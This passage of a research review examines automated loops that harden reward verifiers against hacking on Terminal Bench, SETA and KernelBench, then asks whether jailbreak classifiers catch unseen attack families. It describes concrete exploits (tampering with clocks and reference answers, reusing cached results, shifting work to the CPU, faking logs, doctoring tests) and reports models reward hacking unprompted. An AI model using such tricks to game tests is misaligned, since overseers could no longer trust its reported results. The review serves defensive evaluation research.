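The rest of the method is similar to June's, with up to 15 rounds. The hacker can read the verifier's code and the list of files throughout. GPT-5.6-Luna did the hardening on Terminal Bench and SETA, and GPT-5.6-Terra did it on KernelBench. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presents Luna as the cheapest of three models, at a fifth of the price of the flagship, Sol. A low price makes a lot of searching affordable. Zeng and colleagues estimate that hardening cost $1.45 per task on Terminal Bench, $1.65 on SETA and $4.42 on KernelBench, excluding some smaller charges.

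The researchers also replaced the single solver check with the three checks described earlier: a review, a replay of known solutions and a fresh solve. The review protects the tests and rejects patches that demand more numerical precision than the benchmark does. They built the initial replay collection from weaker models' earlier solutions, after removing those that cheated. A solution that passes the fresh solve can be added to the collection.

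A patch that fails goes back to the fixer with the reasons. If the fresh solve fails, another model that can see the verifier's code may attempt the task, to help the fixer understand what the patched verifier requires. Success on this assisted attempt doesn't count towards accepting the patch.

### The October results against blind attackers

GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro attacked the results, with three attempts per task. An attack counted as a success only if it earned the reward and Sol, as judge, confirmed that it was a hack. The table gives success rates per attempt for attackers without the code or any hints. The last column compares the rate after the loop with the rate after separation to isolate the effect of the patches.

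| Benchmark | Attacker | ASR before | After separation | After the loop | Retained reduction | Loop alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench (102 tasks) | Sol | 43.5% | 19.9% | 7.8% | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| | Opus 5 | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 19.9% | 8.2% | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| SETA (155 tasks) | Sol | 69.0% | 46.9% | 20.2% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Opus 5 | 90.1% | 62.8% | 35.1% | 0.61 | 0.44 |
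| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.2% | 63.2% | 27.5% | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| KernelBench (53 tasks) | Sol | 85.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.00 | undefined |
| | Opus 5 | 93.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.9% | 1.3% | 1.9% | 0.96 | below 0 |

Separation accounts for much of the improvement on Terminal Bench, but people designed it, and it would work the same way whatever exploits Luna had found. The last column is therefore the better measure of whether a weaker model's discoveries protect against a stronger model. On Terminal Bench, Luna's patches removed about 60% of the attacks that still worked after separation. This is close to the 57% in June, although the models and the selection of tasks were different.

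The near-perfect results on KernelBench provide almost no evidence about patches, because separation and the external clock had already cut every blind attacker's success rate to about 3% or less before Terra made its first repair. The small rise for Gemini 3.1 Pro is probably one extra success in about 160 attempts. June's KernelBench result is better evidence because there the loop itself produced the isolation.

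The patches seem to carry over between developers about as well as they do within one family. If Luna's patches depended on habits that OpenAI's models share, they should work better against Sol than against Opus 5, which comes from Anthropic. They did on SETA, but on Terminal Bench they worked about equally well against both. In June, patches written by a Google model also stopped every attack by Claude Opus 4.7.

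The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are weaker evidence than those for Sol and Opus 5. Zeng and colleagues class Gemini as stronger than Luna, but it is older and was the least successful of the three attackers at doing the Terminal Bench tasks honestly. Sol and Opus 5 are more convincing stand-ins for a more capable successor, but they were current at about the same time as Luna, so the experiment tests a gap between cheap and expensive models more than a gap between generations.

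The choice of tasks probably also makes the patches look more effective than they are. The 102 Terminal Bench tasks are ones that Luna could both solve and hack. This leaves out tasks whose only weaknesses Luna couldn't find, which is where we would expect a weaker model's patches to fail. The SETA tasks came from those already known to be hackable, so the starting rates don't represent the whole benchmark.

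Zeng and colleagues also report that, after hardening, Opus 5 failed in all three attempts on 201 (68%) of the 295 tasks it had initially broken across the three benchmarks. Most of the remaining tasks were from SETA, where it could still break about half of the set.

### When the attacker can read the verifier

The hacker in the loop could read the verifier's code, but the blind attackers could not. The blind attackers were more capable than the hacker but had less information, so testing against them doesn't isolate the effect of capability. Zeng and colleagues also ran a test that does, in which the stronger model had the same information as the weaker one.

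| Benchmark | Attacker | ASR before | After separation | After the loop | Retained reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench | Sol | 82.4% | 89.9% | 49.3% | 0.40 |
| | Opus 5 | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% | 0.36 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 78.4% | 40.2% | 0.52 |
| SETA | Sol | 80.6% | 86.5% | 66.2% | 0.18 |
| | Opus 5 | 98.9% | 95.1% | 74.2% | 0.25 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.9% | 86.7% | 71.8% | 0.23 |
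| KernelBench | Sol | 95.6% | 96.9% | 62.9% | 0.34 |
| | Opus 5 | 98.1% | 92.5% | 81.1% | 0.17 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.2% | 74.2% | 44.0% | 0.31 |

Separation helped very little here, and the success rate rose in four of the nine cases. Nearly all of the improvement came from the patches, so they carried over to some extent. But the patched verifiers were still easy to beat. With three attempts, Opus 5 broke 71.6% of the Terminal Bench tasks and more than 85% in each of the other two benchmarks.

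One KernelBench task shows how a verifier can hold against a weaker attacker and still fail against a stronger one. The task is to compute averages quickly, and the agent could no longer tamper with the clock. Terra, as the hacker, first tampered with the saved reference answers, then copied them, and then altered the reference program. The fixer blocked each attack in turn. The hacker then submitted a program that gave correct answers when the verifier checked them and meaningless ones when it only measured speed. The fixer made the verifier check every timed run, but every run had the same input, so the hacker computed the answer once and reused it. The fixer then supplied a new input for each run.

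Terra failed in its next three attacks, and the loop marked the task as robust. Opus 5 later found an exploit that Terra had missed. It moved the real calculation to the CPU and gave the GPU only trivial work. The external clock had not been tampered with, but it timed only the GPU, so it reported a huge speed-up.

Patches held better on other tasks. In one from SETA, the agent has to repair a program that starts and stops other processes. Luna found four ways to fake the result, and the fixer's last patch stopped the agent's program from changing the files used to test it. Opus 5, reading the code, faked the result in all three attempts before the loop and in none of the three afterwards.

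More searching by the weaker model kept helping against attackers that could read the code. On Terminal Bench, Opus 5's success rate with access to the code fell from 96.1% after separation to 72.9% after five rounds and 63.1% after fifteen. Its blind success rate fell only from 13.1% to 12.1% between the fifth and fifteenth rounds.

Which set of results matters more depends on what the attacker can learn. Zhong and colleagues regard the blind attacker as the realistic one, because an agent in training or under test normally sees only the task. That seems reasonable for a private verifier. But anyone can read a public benchmark's verifier code, and a model with internet access might be able to find it. The protection against blind attackers may therefore depend partly on secrecy that a public benchmark doesn't have.

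Neither experiment lets us calculate the generalisation gap, because neither team ran the loop's own model on the same final test. Luna and Terra failed to break some tasks that Opus 5 then broke, but we don't know what their success rates would have been across the whole set.

### The cost to legitimate work

In June, the benign pass rate on Terminal Bench fell from 76.1% to 65.2%, so the patched verifiers rejected roughly one in seven of the honest attempts that would have passed before. Every patch had to pass the solver's check, but this only shows that at least one legitimate solution still works.

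In one task, the agent had to debug a program for logistic regression, a common statistical method. Hackers had been faking the signal that the calculation had finished successfully. The fixer's patch compared the program's intermediate calculations with those of a reference version. This stopped the fakes, but it also rejected honest solutions that used a slightly different form of the method, such as one with a penalty to keep the estimates small.

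The three checks in October largely prevented this on Terminal Bench. Opus 5's benign pass rate went from 93.1% to 91.2%, Sol's rose by two points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by less than two. When Zeng and colleagues ran the loop without the checks, Opus 5's rate dropped to 71.2%, with most of the drop occurring within two rounds.

Opus 5 also had a lower attack success rate against the verifiers hardened without checks than against those hardened with them. The rates were 7.5% and 12.1% when it attacked blind, and 57.5% and 63.1% when it had the code. Anyone looking only at attack success rates would conclude that the checks had made the verifiers worse.

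When one check is removed, the others seem to compensate. Removing only the replay lowered the benign pass rate to 87.6%, while removing only the review or only the fresh solve did not visibly lower it. Removing all three did much more harm than those separate effects would suggest. The fresh solve can still be worth running on particular tasks, as it was for the faulty patch that had passed all 11 replays.

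The checks were less successful on SETA. Sol's benign pass rate fell by about 4 points, Opus 5's by 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8, from 92.5% to 84.5%. Some of the lost passes may have been cheating that the checks were right to reject. Zeng and colleagues counted a benign attempt as a pass whenever it earned the reward, without asking a judge whether the model had cheated, so the earlier passes may include shortcuts that models took even when told to work honestly.

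The share of legitimate programs that the patches wrongly reject also depends on which model wrote the programs. On KernelBench in June, the verifier from round 11 accepted 94% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's legitimate programs but only 22% of Claude Opus 4.7's. One of the patches ran each timed trial in a new thread, which broke a legitimate way of calling the GPU's math library that Opus used often and Gemini rarely used. A developer who tested the patches only on Gemini's programs would have thought they did almost no harm.

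## Do the patches overfit to the exploits that were found?

A patch overfits when it blocks the exploits that the loop found and little else. The full June method showed almost no sign of overfitting on KernelBench, where the stronger models' blind attacks eventually all failed. But that method let the hacker read the verifier's code and shared fixes across tasks. When Zhong and colleagues removed both advantages, the patches overfitted badly.

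### What a blind hacker misses

Zhong and colleagues ran the KernelBench loop with and without each advantage, then tested each final verifier on the matrix multiplication task. The stronger models made their own attacks without hints and tried 15 exploits that other teams had published.

| Loop | Rounds until marked robust | Gemini 3.1 Pro, own attacks | Claude Opus 4.7, own attacks | Gemini, published exploits | Opus, published exploits |
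|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patches | – | 76% | 61% | 62% | 44% |
| Blind hacker, no shared fixes | 2 | 20% | 61% | 52% | 44% |
| Blind hacker, shared fixes | 5 | 0% | 6% | 6% | 2% |
| Hacker reads code, no shared fixes | 8 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Hacker reads code, shared fixes | Not within 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With neither advantage, the hacker ran out of working exploits after two rounds and the loop marked the task as robust. The retained reduction was 0.74 for Gemini's own attacks but zero for Opus's, and about 30 of Opus's 49 attacks still worked. A developer who tested the patches only with Gemini would have seen a large improvement and had no reason to suspect that another model's attacks could still succeed.

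Even for Gemini, the patches blocked little beyond the exploits it tended to use on its own. They cut its success rate with the published exploits only from 62% to 52%, a retained reduction of 0.16. They did no visible harm to legitimate work, so their only problem was being too narrow.

The loop that finished soonest left the most exploits open, while the hacker with both advantages was still finding new ones when the run ended. A quick "robust" verdict may therefore reflect the hacker's limits more than the verifier's quality.

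The October experiment on Terminal Bench had a similar result. Zeng and colleagues ran a version in which the hacker, GPT-5.6-Luna, couldn't see the verifier's code. Its patches lowered Claude Opus 5's blind success rate from 30.1% to 26.8% in two rounds, but only to 25.8% by the fifteenth. When Luna could read the code, its patches lowered the rate to 12.1%.

### Exploits that people devised

On Terminal Bench, even the full June method worked much better against agents' own attacks than against exploits devised by people. The retained reduction was 0.57 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks (39% to 17%) but only 0.22 for eight exploits published by human researchers (50% to 39%). At least one of the eight still worked on 92% of the patched tasks.

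The written descriptions make an attacker's job easier, but Gemini had them both before and after patching, so they don't readily explain the smaller reduction. The kind of exploit probably matters more. All eight exploits tamper with the environment in which the tests run, for example by replacing a program that the tests rely on. Agents seldom choose this approach themselves. Of the 3,632 hacks in the audit of terminal benchmarks, Bercovich and colleagues classed 62% as hollow implementations, which pass the tests but contain no real logic, and only 12% as replacing or altering system programs. Gemini 3 Flash, the June hacker, wasn't in that audit, but if it hacks in similar ways, the fixer would have seen few examples of the kind of exploit that people had concentrated on.

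The loop can block exploits found by people. The full method blocked every attempt to use the published KernelBench exploits, some of which people had found. Most exploits in that collection attack the timing and checking code that all the tasks share, so hackers working on 100 tasks were searching the same code for weaknesses.

Patches can also make tasks more vulnerable to a family of exploits that the hacker never tries. In one Terminal Bench run with a blind hacker and fixes shared across tasks, the confirmed success rate of Gemini's own attacks fell from 35.7% to 17.1%, but its success rate with the human exploits rose from 42.9% to 50.7%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that no patch addressed exploits of this kind because the blind hacker never used them, and that the patches added scripts that these exploits could hijack. The rise is smaller and could be due to chance if we count every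 attempt that passed the verifier, instead of only those that a language model judged to be hacks.

### One large repair or many small ones

If patches overfit because the fixer sees too few exploits, it might help to collect many exploits before repairing the verifier once. Zeng and colleagues tried this on Terminal Bench. The hacker had up to 45 attempts at each separated but unpatched verifier, and the fixer received up to 15 successful attacks before making a single repair. They compared this with the usual loop, in which the hacker attacks again after each repair, and ran both methods with and without the checks that protect legitimate solutions. Opus 5 then attacked the repaired verifiers.

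| Method | ASR, reading the code | ASR, blind | Benign pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation only | 96.1% | 30.1% | 94.4% |
| One repair, with checks | 83.3% | 24.5% | 93.8% |
| Repeated repair, with checks | 63.1% | 12.1% | 91.2% |
| One repair, no checks | 72.5% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Repeated repair, no checks | 57.5% | 7.5% | 71.2% |

Repeated repair did better than single repair in both pairs. Single repair came closest without the checks, at 72.5%, but part of that improvement came from rejecting more attempts of every kind, including honest ones.

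The comparison isn't quite fair because repeated repair also used more computing power. Zeng and colleagues list this as a limitation and put the cost at $1.45 per task, compared with $0.24 for the single repair. However, Opus 5's success rate with the code had already fallen to 76.8% after two rounds of the repeated method with checks. Those two rounds allowed the hacker at most six attempts but produced a stronger verifier than one repair based on up to 45 attempts, so the amount of searching is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

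The Astropy task described earlier shows another factor that may be involved. After separation, the verifier ran in a fresh container but still received the agent's whole project folder, so the agent could submit doctored tests. Under both methods, the fixer gave the verifier its own tests. With the single repair, those tests relied on a comparison function from the numerical library NumPy, and the agent's code could alter that function while the tests were running.

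In the repeated loop, the hacker attacked that function next, which it had little reason to do while it could earn the reward by doctoring the tests. The fixer eventually moved the comparison into the tests themselves. After further attacks, it made the verifier check the answers independently and confirm that every test had run.

Opus 5, reading the code, succeeded in all three attempts to beat the verifier that had been repaired once, but never beat the one that had been repaired repeatedly. More attacks on the original verifier might have revealed some of the weaknesses that the later repairs fixed, but a hacker rewarded for any success tends to keep using the easiest exploit until a patch closes it.

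### Removing access instead of adding checks

Zeng and colleagues' ablations also let us compare patches with a structural change. Opus 5 attacked the Terminal Bench verifiers with and without 15 rounds of patching, and with and without the verifier separated from the agent's workspace.

| Verifier | ASR with published exploits | ASR, blind | ASR, reading the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.4% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
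| Separation, no patches | 18.3% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| Patches, no separation | 82.0% | 33.3% | 92.8% |
| Separation and patches | 5.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

The published exploits are the same eight human exploits that resisted the June patches. Separation cut their success rate from 95.4% to 18.3% before the loop had found any exploits, whereas 15 rounds of patching without separation left it at 82.0%. A patch that detects one replaced program doesn't stop the agent from replacing a different one. If the verifier runs in a container that the agent has never touched, it doesn't matter which program the agent replaced in its own container.

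This test of separation isn't completely independent, because the June team had studied the published exploits before helping to design the automated method, although the method itself received none of them. The 18.3% figure may also make separation look more effective than it is. Opus 5 succeeded more often after separation when it had no hints (30.1% of attempts), perhaps because the hints drew its attention to methods that no longer worked. So an attacker that rarely succeeds with old exploits may still do well with new ones.

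Separation alone did almost nothing against an Opus 5 that could read the code, because the attacker could still exploit weaknesses in what the verifier checked. But it made the patches much more useful. Patching lowered the success rate by 33 percentage points with separation and by only 6.5 without it. This is probably because an attacker in a shared container can bypass a good check by tampering with the programs that run it. Separation prevents that tampering, so the attacker has to get past the check itself.

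### Why the patches overfit

One cause is that an attacker model tends to repeat whatever works. OpenAI wrote in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or come up with new ones that fail. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) measured the trade-off between success and diversity by training small models to attack GPT-4 Turbo. An attacker trained only to succeed did so 96% of the time, but its attacks were nearly identical, with a diversity score of 0.02. An untrained attacker given an example scored 0.24 for diversity and succeeded 1% of the time.

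Beutel and colleagues then gave the attacker many different goals and rewarded it for using tactics unlike those it had just tried. The diversity score rose to 0.14, and the attacker still succeeded 79% of the time. But such scores can be misleading. Attacks from a rival method scored higher on diversity than those of the attacker trained only to succeed, yet the researchers found that the rival's attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader.

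OpenAI's later attacker, GPT-Red, had a similar problem when it trained against a single defender, and Wallace and colleagues made its attacks more varied by adding more defenders. The hackers in the verifier experiments weren't trained to attack, so they may repeat themselves less, but each search still ends at the first exploit that earns the reward. Repeated repairs push the hacker towards other exploits, much as a reward for diversity would.

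Models also differ in which exploits they use, even within the same family. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes two small Qwen2.5 models that learned to cheat on the same arithmetic puzzles. The larger one, which had first trained on example solutions, always tampered with the file that checked the answer. The smaller one, trained by reinforcement learning alone, always altered the problem to suit its answer. If a developer had used the larger model to find exploits and then protected the checking file, the patch would have stopped all of that model's hacks and none of the smaller one's. The two models differed in both size and training, so we can't tell which was responsible.

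Current models also differ in how they cheat. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi et al., 2026) examined records of agents that had to improve a small language model, and found 36 cases of reward hacking. Of the 24 by GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, 22 involved writing training data from the test questions. OpenAI's models cheated only four times, and in three of those they reran the same method with different random seeds and kept the best result. Models from the same company differed too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 used test questions every time, while its Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of tricks. There were just four cases for Opus, so these results only hint at each model's habits. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) also reports that older models favoured different kinds of exploit.

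These agents cheated without being told to, so the differences may reflect their inclination to cheat more than their ability. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, measured the two separately in *Investigating reward hacking*. It trained models on examples of 13 types of exploit in coding problems and tested them on 13 other types. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new ones. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, but Qwen's rate fell below 5%.

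This is mildly encouraging for a discover-and-patch loop. The hacker is told to cheat, so a model that rarely cheats unprompted can still be a useful source of exploits. But two models that each find 35% of a set may not find the same 35%, and patches built from one model's exploits carry over to the other only where their discoveries overlap.

The third cause is that a fix may match a symptom of the weakness without removing the weakness itself. The same problem occurs in automatic bug repair, where a program can pass the test that guided the repair and still be faulty. *P2Patch* (2026), a system for repairing security flaws, therefore has an agent attack each patched program again to look for a different exploit of the same flaw.

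In their June instructions, Zhong and colleagues told the fixer to repair the root cause and not just the symptom, but an instruction doesn't guarantee that it will. In the SETA task about a program that starts and stops other processes, the fixer approached the root cause gradually. The hacker first faked log entries saying that the processes had shut down, so the fixer made the verifier watch the processes themselves. The hacker then rewrote a process that was supposed to resist shutdown so that it would stop quietly. After the fixer added a check for that, the hacker started decoys that looked like the expected processes, and after another check it wrote replacements that imitated their behaviour more closely.

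Each of these checks compared the result with what an honest solution should look like, and the hacker responded with a better imitation. The fixer finally ran the agent's program with no permission for the program to change the original files, and this patch later held against Opus 5. If the loop had ended a round earlier, the verifier would have gained checks but kept the same underlying weakness.

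A patch may even fail to stop the exploit that prompted it. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) recommends running the repaired test on the exploit instead of trusting a language model's verdict that the test blocks it. None of the October loop's three checks replays the original exploit, though the next round of attacks can expose a patch that doesn't work. A single repair has no next round, which might be another reason it did worse.

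Sorting exploits into families doesn't fully solve this problem either. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted four types of weakness in 21 text-based games. Models' hacking rates varied widely even between weaknesses of the same type, partly because some were easier to find. A hacker can therefore miss an exploit from a family that the developer thinks is already covered.

### Do models of one generation share a repertoire?

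Zhong and colleagues respond to the worry about narrow searches by arguing that models of one generation share a set of exploits because they trained on similar data. The result for Opus 4.7 counts against a simple version of this argument. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 belong to roughly the same generation, but on one task the patches from Flash's blind search stopped about three-quarters of Gemini 3.1 Pro's successful attacks and none of Opus's.

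Partway through, the full June loop produced results that conflict with the idea that models share exploits within a developer's family instead of across a generation. A Gemini model had written the patches, but after the researchers relaxed the verifier's overly strict checks, the round 5 version let through 61% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks and only 2% of Opus's. It seems more likely that each model relies heavily on a few tricks for a given task, so its success rate changes sharply when a patch blocks one of them or a later change lets it through again. We should expect large swings like these with a single task and one run of each version of the loop.

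The result for shared fixes still partly supports the argument. When Flash stayed blind but could use fixes from other tasks, Opus's success rate fell from 61% to 6%. Flash was no more capable than before and knew no more about any single verifier, but each verifier now benefited from searches on many tasks. Those searches may have found the tricks that Opus used, or the fixers may have written general repairs that happened to block them. Either way, a contemporary of Opus produced defences that stopped most of its attacks.

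Models of one generation may well share most of their exploits, but a single search finds only a small part of them. The argument is fairly convincing for a loop that covers many tasks and continues after each patch, but weak for a blind hacker that stops after two rounds.

### Conditions that favour carry-over

Patches carry over best when the fixer can change what the agent controls as well as what the verifier checks. When Zeng and colleagues stopped the October fixer from shortening the list of files that reach the verifier, Opus 5's success rate with the code rose from 63.1% under the full method to 86.6%, and its blind success rate rose from 12.1% to 24.2%. The fixer could still add checks, so the difference suggests that much of the protection came from removing files an attacker could use.

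The hacker also needs better information than the attacker that the verifier will face. When the October hacker was blind, its patches barely helped against an attacker that could read the verifier's code, and Opus 5 succeeded in 91.2% of attempts. A developer can easily give the hacker this code, but that is only an advantage if attackers can't read it too.

Sharing fixes helps most when tasks have a lot of code in common. On KernelBench, shared fixes made up for most of what a blind hacker missed. The gain was useful but smaller on Terminal Bench, where combining them with a hacker that could read the code lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's blind success rate from 24.0% to 16.9%. Bercovich and colleagues note that the exploits in their collection are specific to individual tasks, which limits how much a fix for one task can help with another.

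The October KernelBench experiment met all of these conditions to some degree. The hacker read the code, tasks shared notes on exploits and repairs, and the clock ran outside the agent's program. Opus 5 still beat one of those verifiers by moving the work to a processor that the clock didn't measure. Protecting a measurement from tampering doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing, and the fixer has no reason to correct that mistake if the hacker never finds it.

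## Do jailbreak classifiers catch attack families missing from their training data?

Jailbreak classifiers often catch a new attack family if it resembles those in their training data, or if the harmful request is still recognisable despite attempts to disguise it. In the most favourable experiments, defences stopped well over 90% of attacks from families missing from their training data. But some widely used classifiers that do well on public jailbreak collections do far worse on prompts from new sources.

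OpenAI hasn't published tests on attack families left out of training, but academic researchers can run such tests more easily because retraining a small classifier takes little compute.

### How the test works

To train a jailbreak classifier, a developer collects jailbreaks and ordinary prompts, labels them, and adjusts a model until it gives the jailbreaks higher scores. The developer then picks a threshold, and the classifier blocks any prompt that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more ordinary prompts.

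Evaluations usually hold out a random part of the data for testing. Every attack family then appears in both the training and test data, so the result measures how well the classifier recognises new examples of families it was trained on. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), which tests detectors that monitor AI agents, treats the score from such a split as an upper bound.

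Leave-one-family-out testing removes an entire family. With five families, the developer trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each family has had its turn. For a family f, the result is

D(f) is the share of attacks from family f that a classifier flags when its training data excludes f. The classifier uses a threshold at which it flags a fixed share of benign prompts.

If a classifier detects an attack family much less often when that family is left out of its training data, its protection depended on having seen the family. The choice of benign examples also matters, because a detector could score well just by recognising the machine an attack came from. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* prevents this by also holding out benign activity from the machines that supplied the missing attacks.

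A jailbreak that the classifier misses succeeds only if it also works on the chatbot behind the classifier. If a classifier catches 95% of an attack family, the family's attack success rate is therefore at most 5%, and probably lower.

### Experiments in which detection held up

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, trained a small language model to tell about 1,500 jailbreaks from almost 14,000 ordinary prompts. With every type of jailbreak in the training data, it caught 98.3% of the jailbreaks. When they left each of five types out of the training data in turn, it caught between 92% and 100% of the missing type.

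The classifier scored lowest on prompts that make a moral argument for breaking the rules, which Hawkins and colleagues consider the most distinct type. Three of the other four types belong to one broader group, so the classifier had trained on closely related types when it was tested on each of them. Hawkins and colleagues sorted most of the jailbreaks into types using other classifiers that were just over 80% accurate. Some jailbreaks of the missing type therefore probably stayed in the training data under the wrong label, which would make the test easier.

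In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that changes the chatbot itself instead of adding a separate classifier. It works on attention heads, the components through which a language model draws on earlier parts of the text. The defence learns to turn the output of a fifth of these heads up or down, depending on the prompt, so that the model refuses harmful requests. They trained it on only 15 harmful and 15 benign prompts.

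The researchers varied the source of the 15 harmful prompts and tested each version on nine kinds of attack. The table gives averages over five open models.

| Harmful training prompts | Attacks rejected | Benign pass rate | Harmless prompts that sound harmful, refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 71.21% | 99.08% | 8.64% |
| Plain harmful requests | 96.44% | 98.52% | 10.32% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 98.32% | 97.00% | 11.12% |
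| Jailbreaks from an automated search | 97.18% | 97.96% | 11.44% |
| Five of each | 96.58% | 97.68% | 10.08% |

The version trained only on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, did almost as well as the version trained on all three kinds. The original models already rejected 71% of the attacks, so the retained reduction, which is 0.88 for both versions, is a better measure of what the defence added.

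These averages include attacks of the kinds used in training, and six of the nine kinds are closely related automated searches for text that makes a model comply. The version trained on plain requests rejected about 97% of the attacks from these searches, and about 94% each of the jailbreaks written by people and those reworded by another language model. Its lowest rejection rate on any one model was 85%.

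The training set is also so small that the choice of prompts can matter more than the number of families. On DeepSeek, the version trained on plain requests rejected 93% of the jailbreaks written by people, while the version whose training included five such jailbreaks rejected only 73%.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores. Its guardrail, AdvGuard, is built to stop users from extracting a chatbot's system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions). The researchers left each of four attack families out of training in turn, and AdvGuard caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average, with no false alarms.

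AdvGuard links each query to the most similar earlier one in the session, and its main classifier uses only the strength and arrangement of these links. All four attacks produce many similar queries, so a family missing from the training data still produces a pattern like those the classifier was trained on. The result provides little evidence about attacks that succeed in a few queries, because this classifier doesn't run until there are about 30 linked queries. A separate classifier checks individual prompts before then, but in one comparison it caught only 69% of attacks when used alone.

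The leave-one-out test was also simpler than real use. When Nayan and colleagues mixed attacks into streams of ordinary questions, AdvGuard caught between 91% and 100% of the attacks and wrongly flagged up to 3.4% of the ordinary questions.

### Experiments in which detection fell

The same experiments with mixed streams included Prompt Guard 2, a classifier from Meta that reads one prompt at a time. Its detection rate varied widely, from about 95% in one attack family to 57% in another and 35% in a third, which came from an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. Nayan and colleagues used the released version without retraining it and don't report which families its training data contained.

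*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether text is harmful, on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new prompts that the researchers wrote. Every guard model did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but it was 57.2 percentage points less accurate on the new prompts than on the public ones. The new prompts made up only a tenth of the total, so this gap lowered its overall score by less than 6 points.

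*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop. A detector from the security company Protect AI had a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlapped with public data. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. On 200 examples the detector had not seen, its score was 0.000, so it caught no attacks.

Memorisation could explain part of both results, because a classifier may have trained on the public prompts used to test it. Classifiers can also learn shortcuts, which are features that distinguish one dataset from another but have little to do with attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites research in which a large fraction of a detector's features were such shortcuts, and testing on random splits inflated scores by several points compared with testing on a dataset left out of training.

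### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how much the missing family differed from the training data. Hawkins and colleagues' classifier did best on attack types similar to ones in its training data and worst on the most distinct type. The change was bigger for the guard models, because the public prompts were openly harmful while the new ones placed the request in a context that made it look legitimate. Both situations can be described as an "unseen family", so the term alone doesn't indicate how hard a test was.

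Whether a classifier catches a new attack family also depends on whether it has learned to detect harmful content or a style of attack. If it detects harmful content, it can catch a new disguise as long as the content is still recognisable. This is probably why AttentionSwitch could learn from plain requests and still reject most jailbreaks. A classifier that has learned a style can catch a familiar trick on any subject but may miss a new trick. The jailbreaks in Hawkins and colleagues' data often mentioned OpenAI or discussed ethics, which suggests that their classifier could rely partly on shared vocabulary.

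This distinction makes the zero in *GuardNet* less surprising. The Protect AI detector is meant to detect prompt injections, which are distinguished mainly by their style. The 200 unseen examples came from JBB-Behaviors, a collection of direct requests, half harmful and half benign, with little in them that resembles an attempt to override instructions. The result shows that the detector is a poor filter for harmful requests, but it's weak evidence about whether it catches new families of injection.

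Testing the same harmful requests with and without the disguise can help show whether a detector recognises the attack style or the request. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) does this for one of its twelve jailbreak families. The original examples of that family all made the same request, so a detector could have scored well by recognising that request. The researchers replaced them with 850 different requests in the same attack style, and also tested those requests without the disguise.

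The same classifier can look strong or weak depending on the false-positive rate at which researchers measure detection. Hawkins and colleagues' classifier missed 8% of the most distinct jailbreak type at its chosen threshold, but its AUC, the probability that it scores a random jailbreak above a random benign prompt, was 0.99. AUC averages over all thresholds, so it can stay high while many attacks pass at the threshold in use.

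*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained without any jailbreaks, so every attack family is new to it. The detector learns how a model's internal representation of a benign prompt normally changes from layer to layer, and flags prompts that behave differently. On Llama 2, it caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary benign prompts and 2% of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

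Catching 95% of jailbreaks is impressive for a detector with no examples to learn from, but flagging 5% of benign prompts is a lot. If a chatbot received a million prompts, of which 1,000 were jailbreaks, the detector would catch 950 of them and also flag about 50,000 legitimate prompts, so about 98% of its flags would be wrong. The developer would probably have to raise the threshold, and attacks from unfamiliar families would be among the first to get through because they are likely to score closest to it.

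Some tests contain too few benign prompts to measure false positives reliably. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) trains on four sources of jailbreaks and tests on five others, but about 97% of its 3,296 test prompts are attacks, so only about 100 are benign. Benign prompts that resemble attacks also help reveal false positives. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) scores prompt-injection detectors separately on such prompts, and *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) includes them in one of its three tests on unseen datasets.

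### Learning a new family from a few examples

A developer may not need to catch a new attack family in advance if the classifier can learn it quickly. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied this approach in *Rapid Response*. They took a handful of jailbreaks from each of several strategies, used a language model to write many similar ones, and retrained a filter on the results. They then tested the filter on more attacks like those it had seen and on variants outside that distribution.

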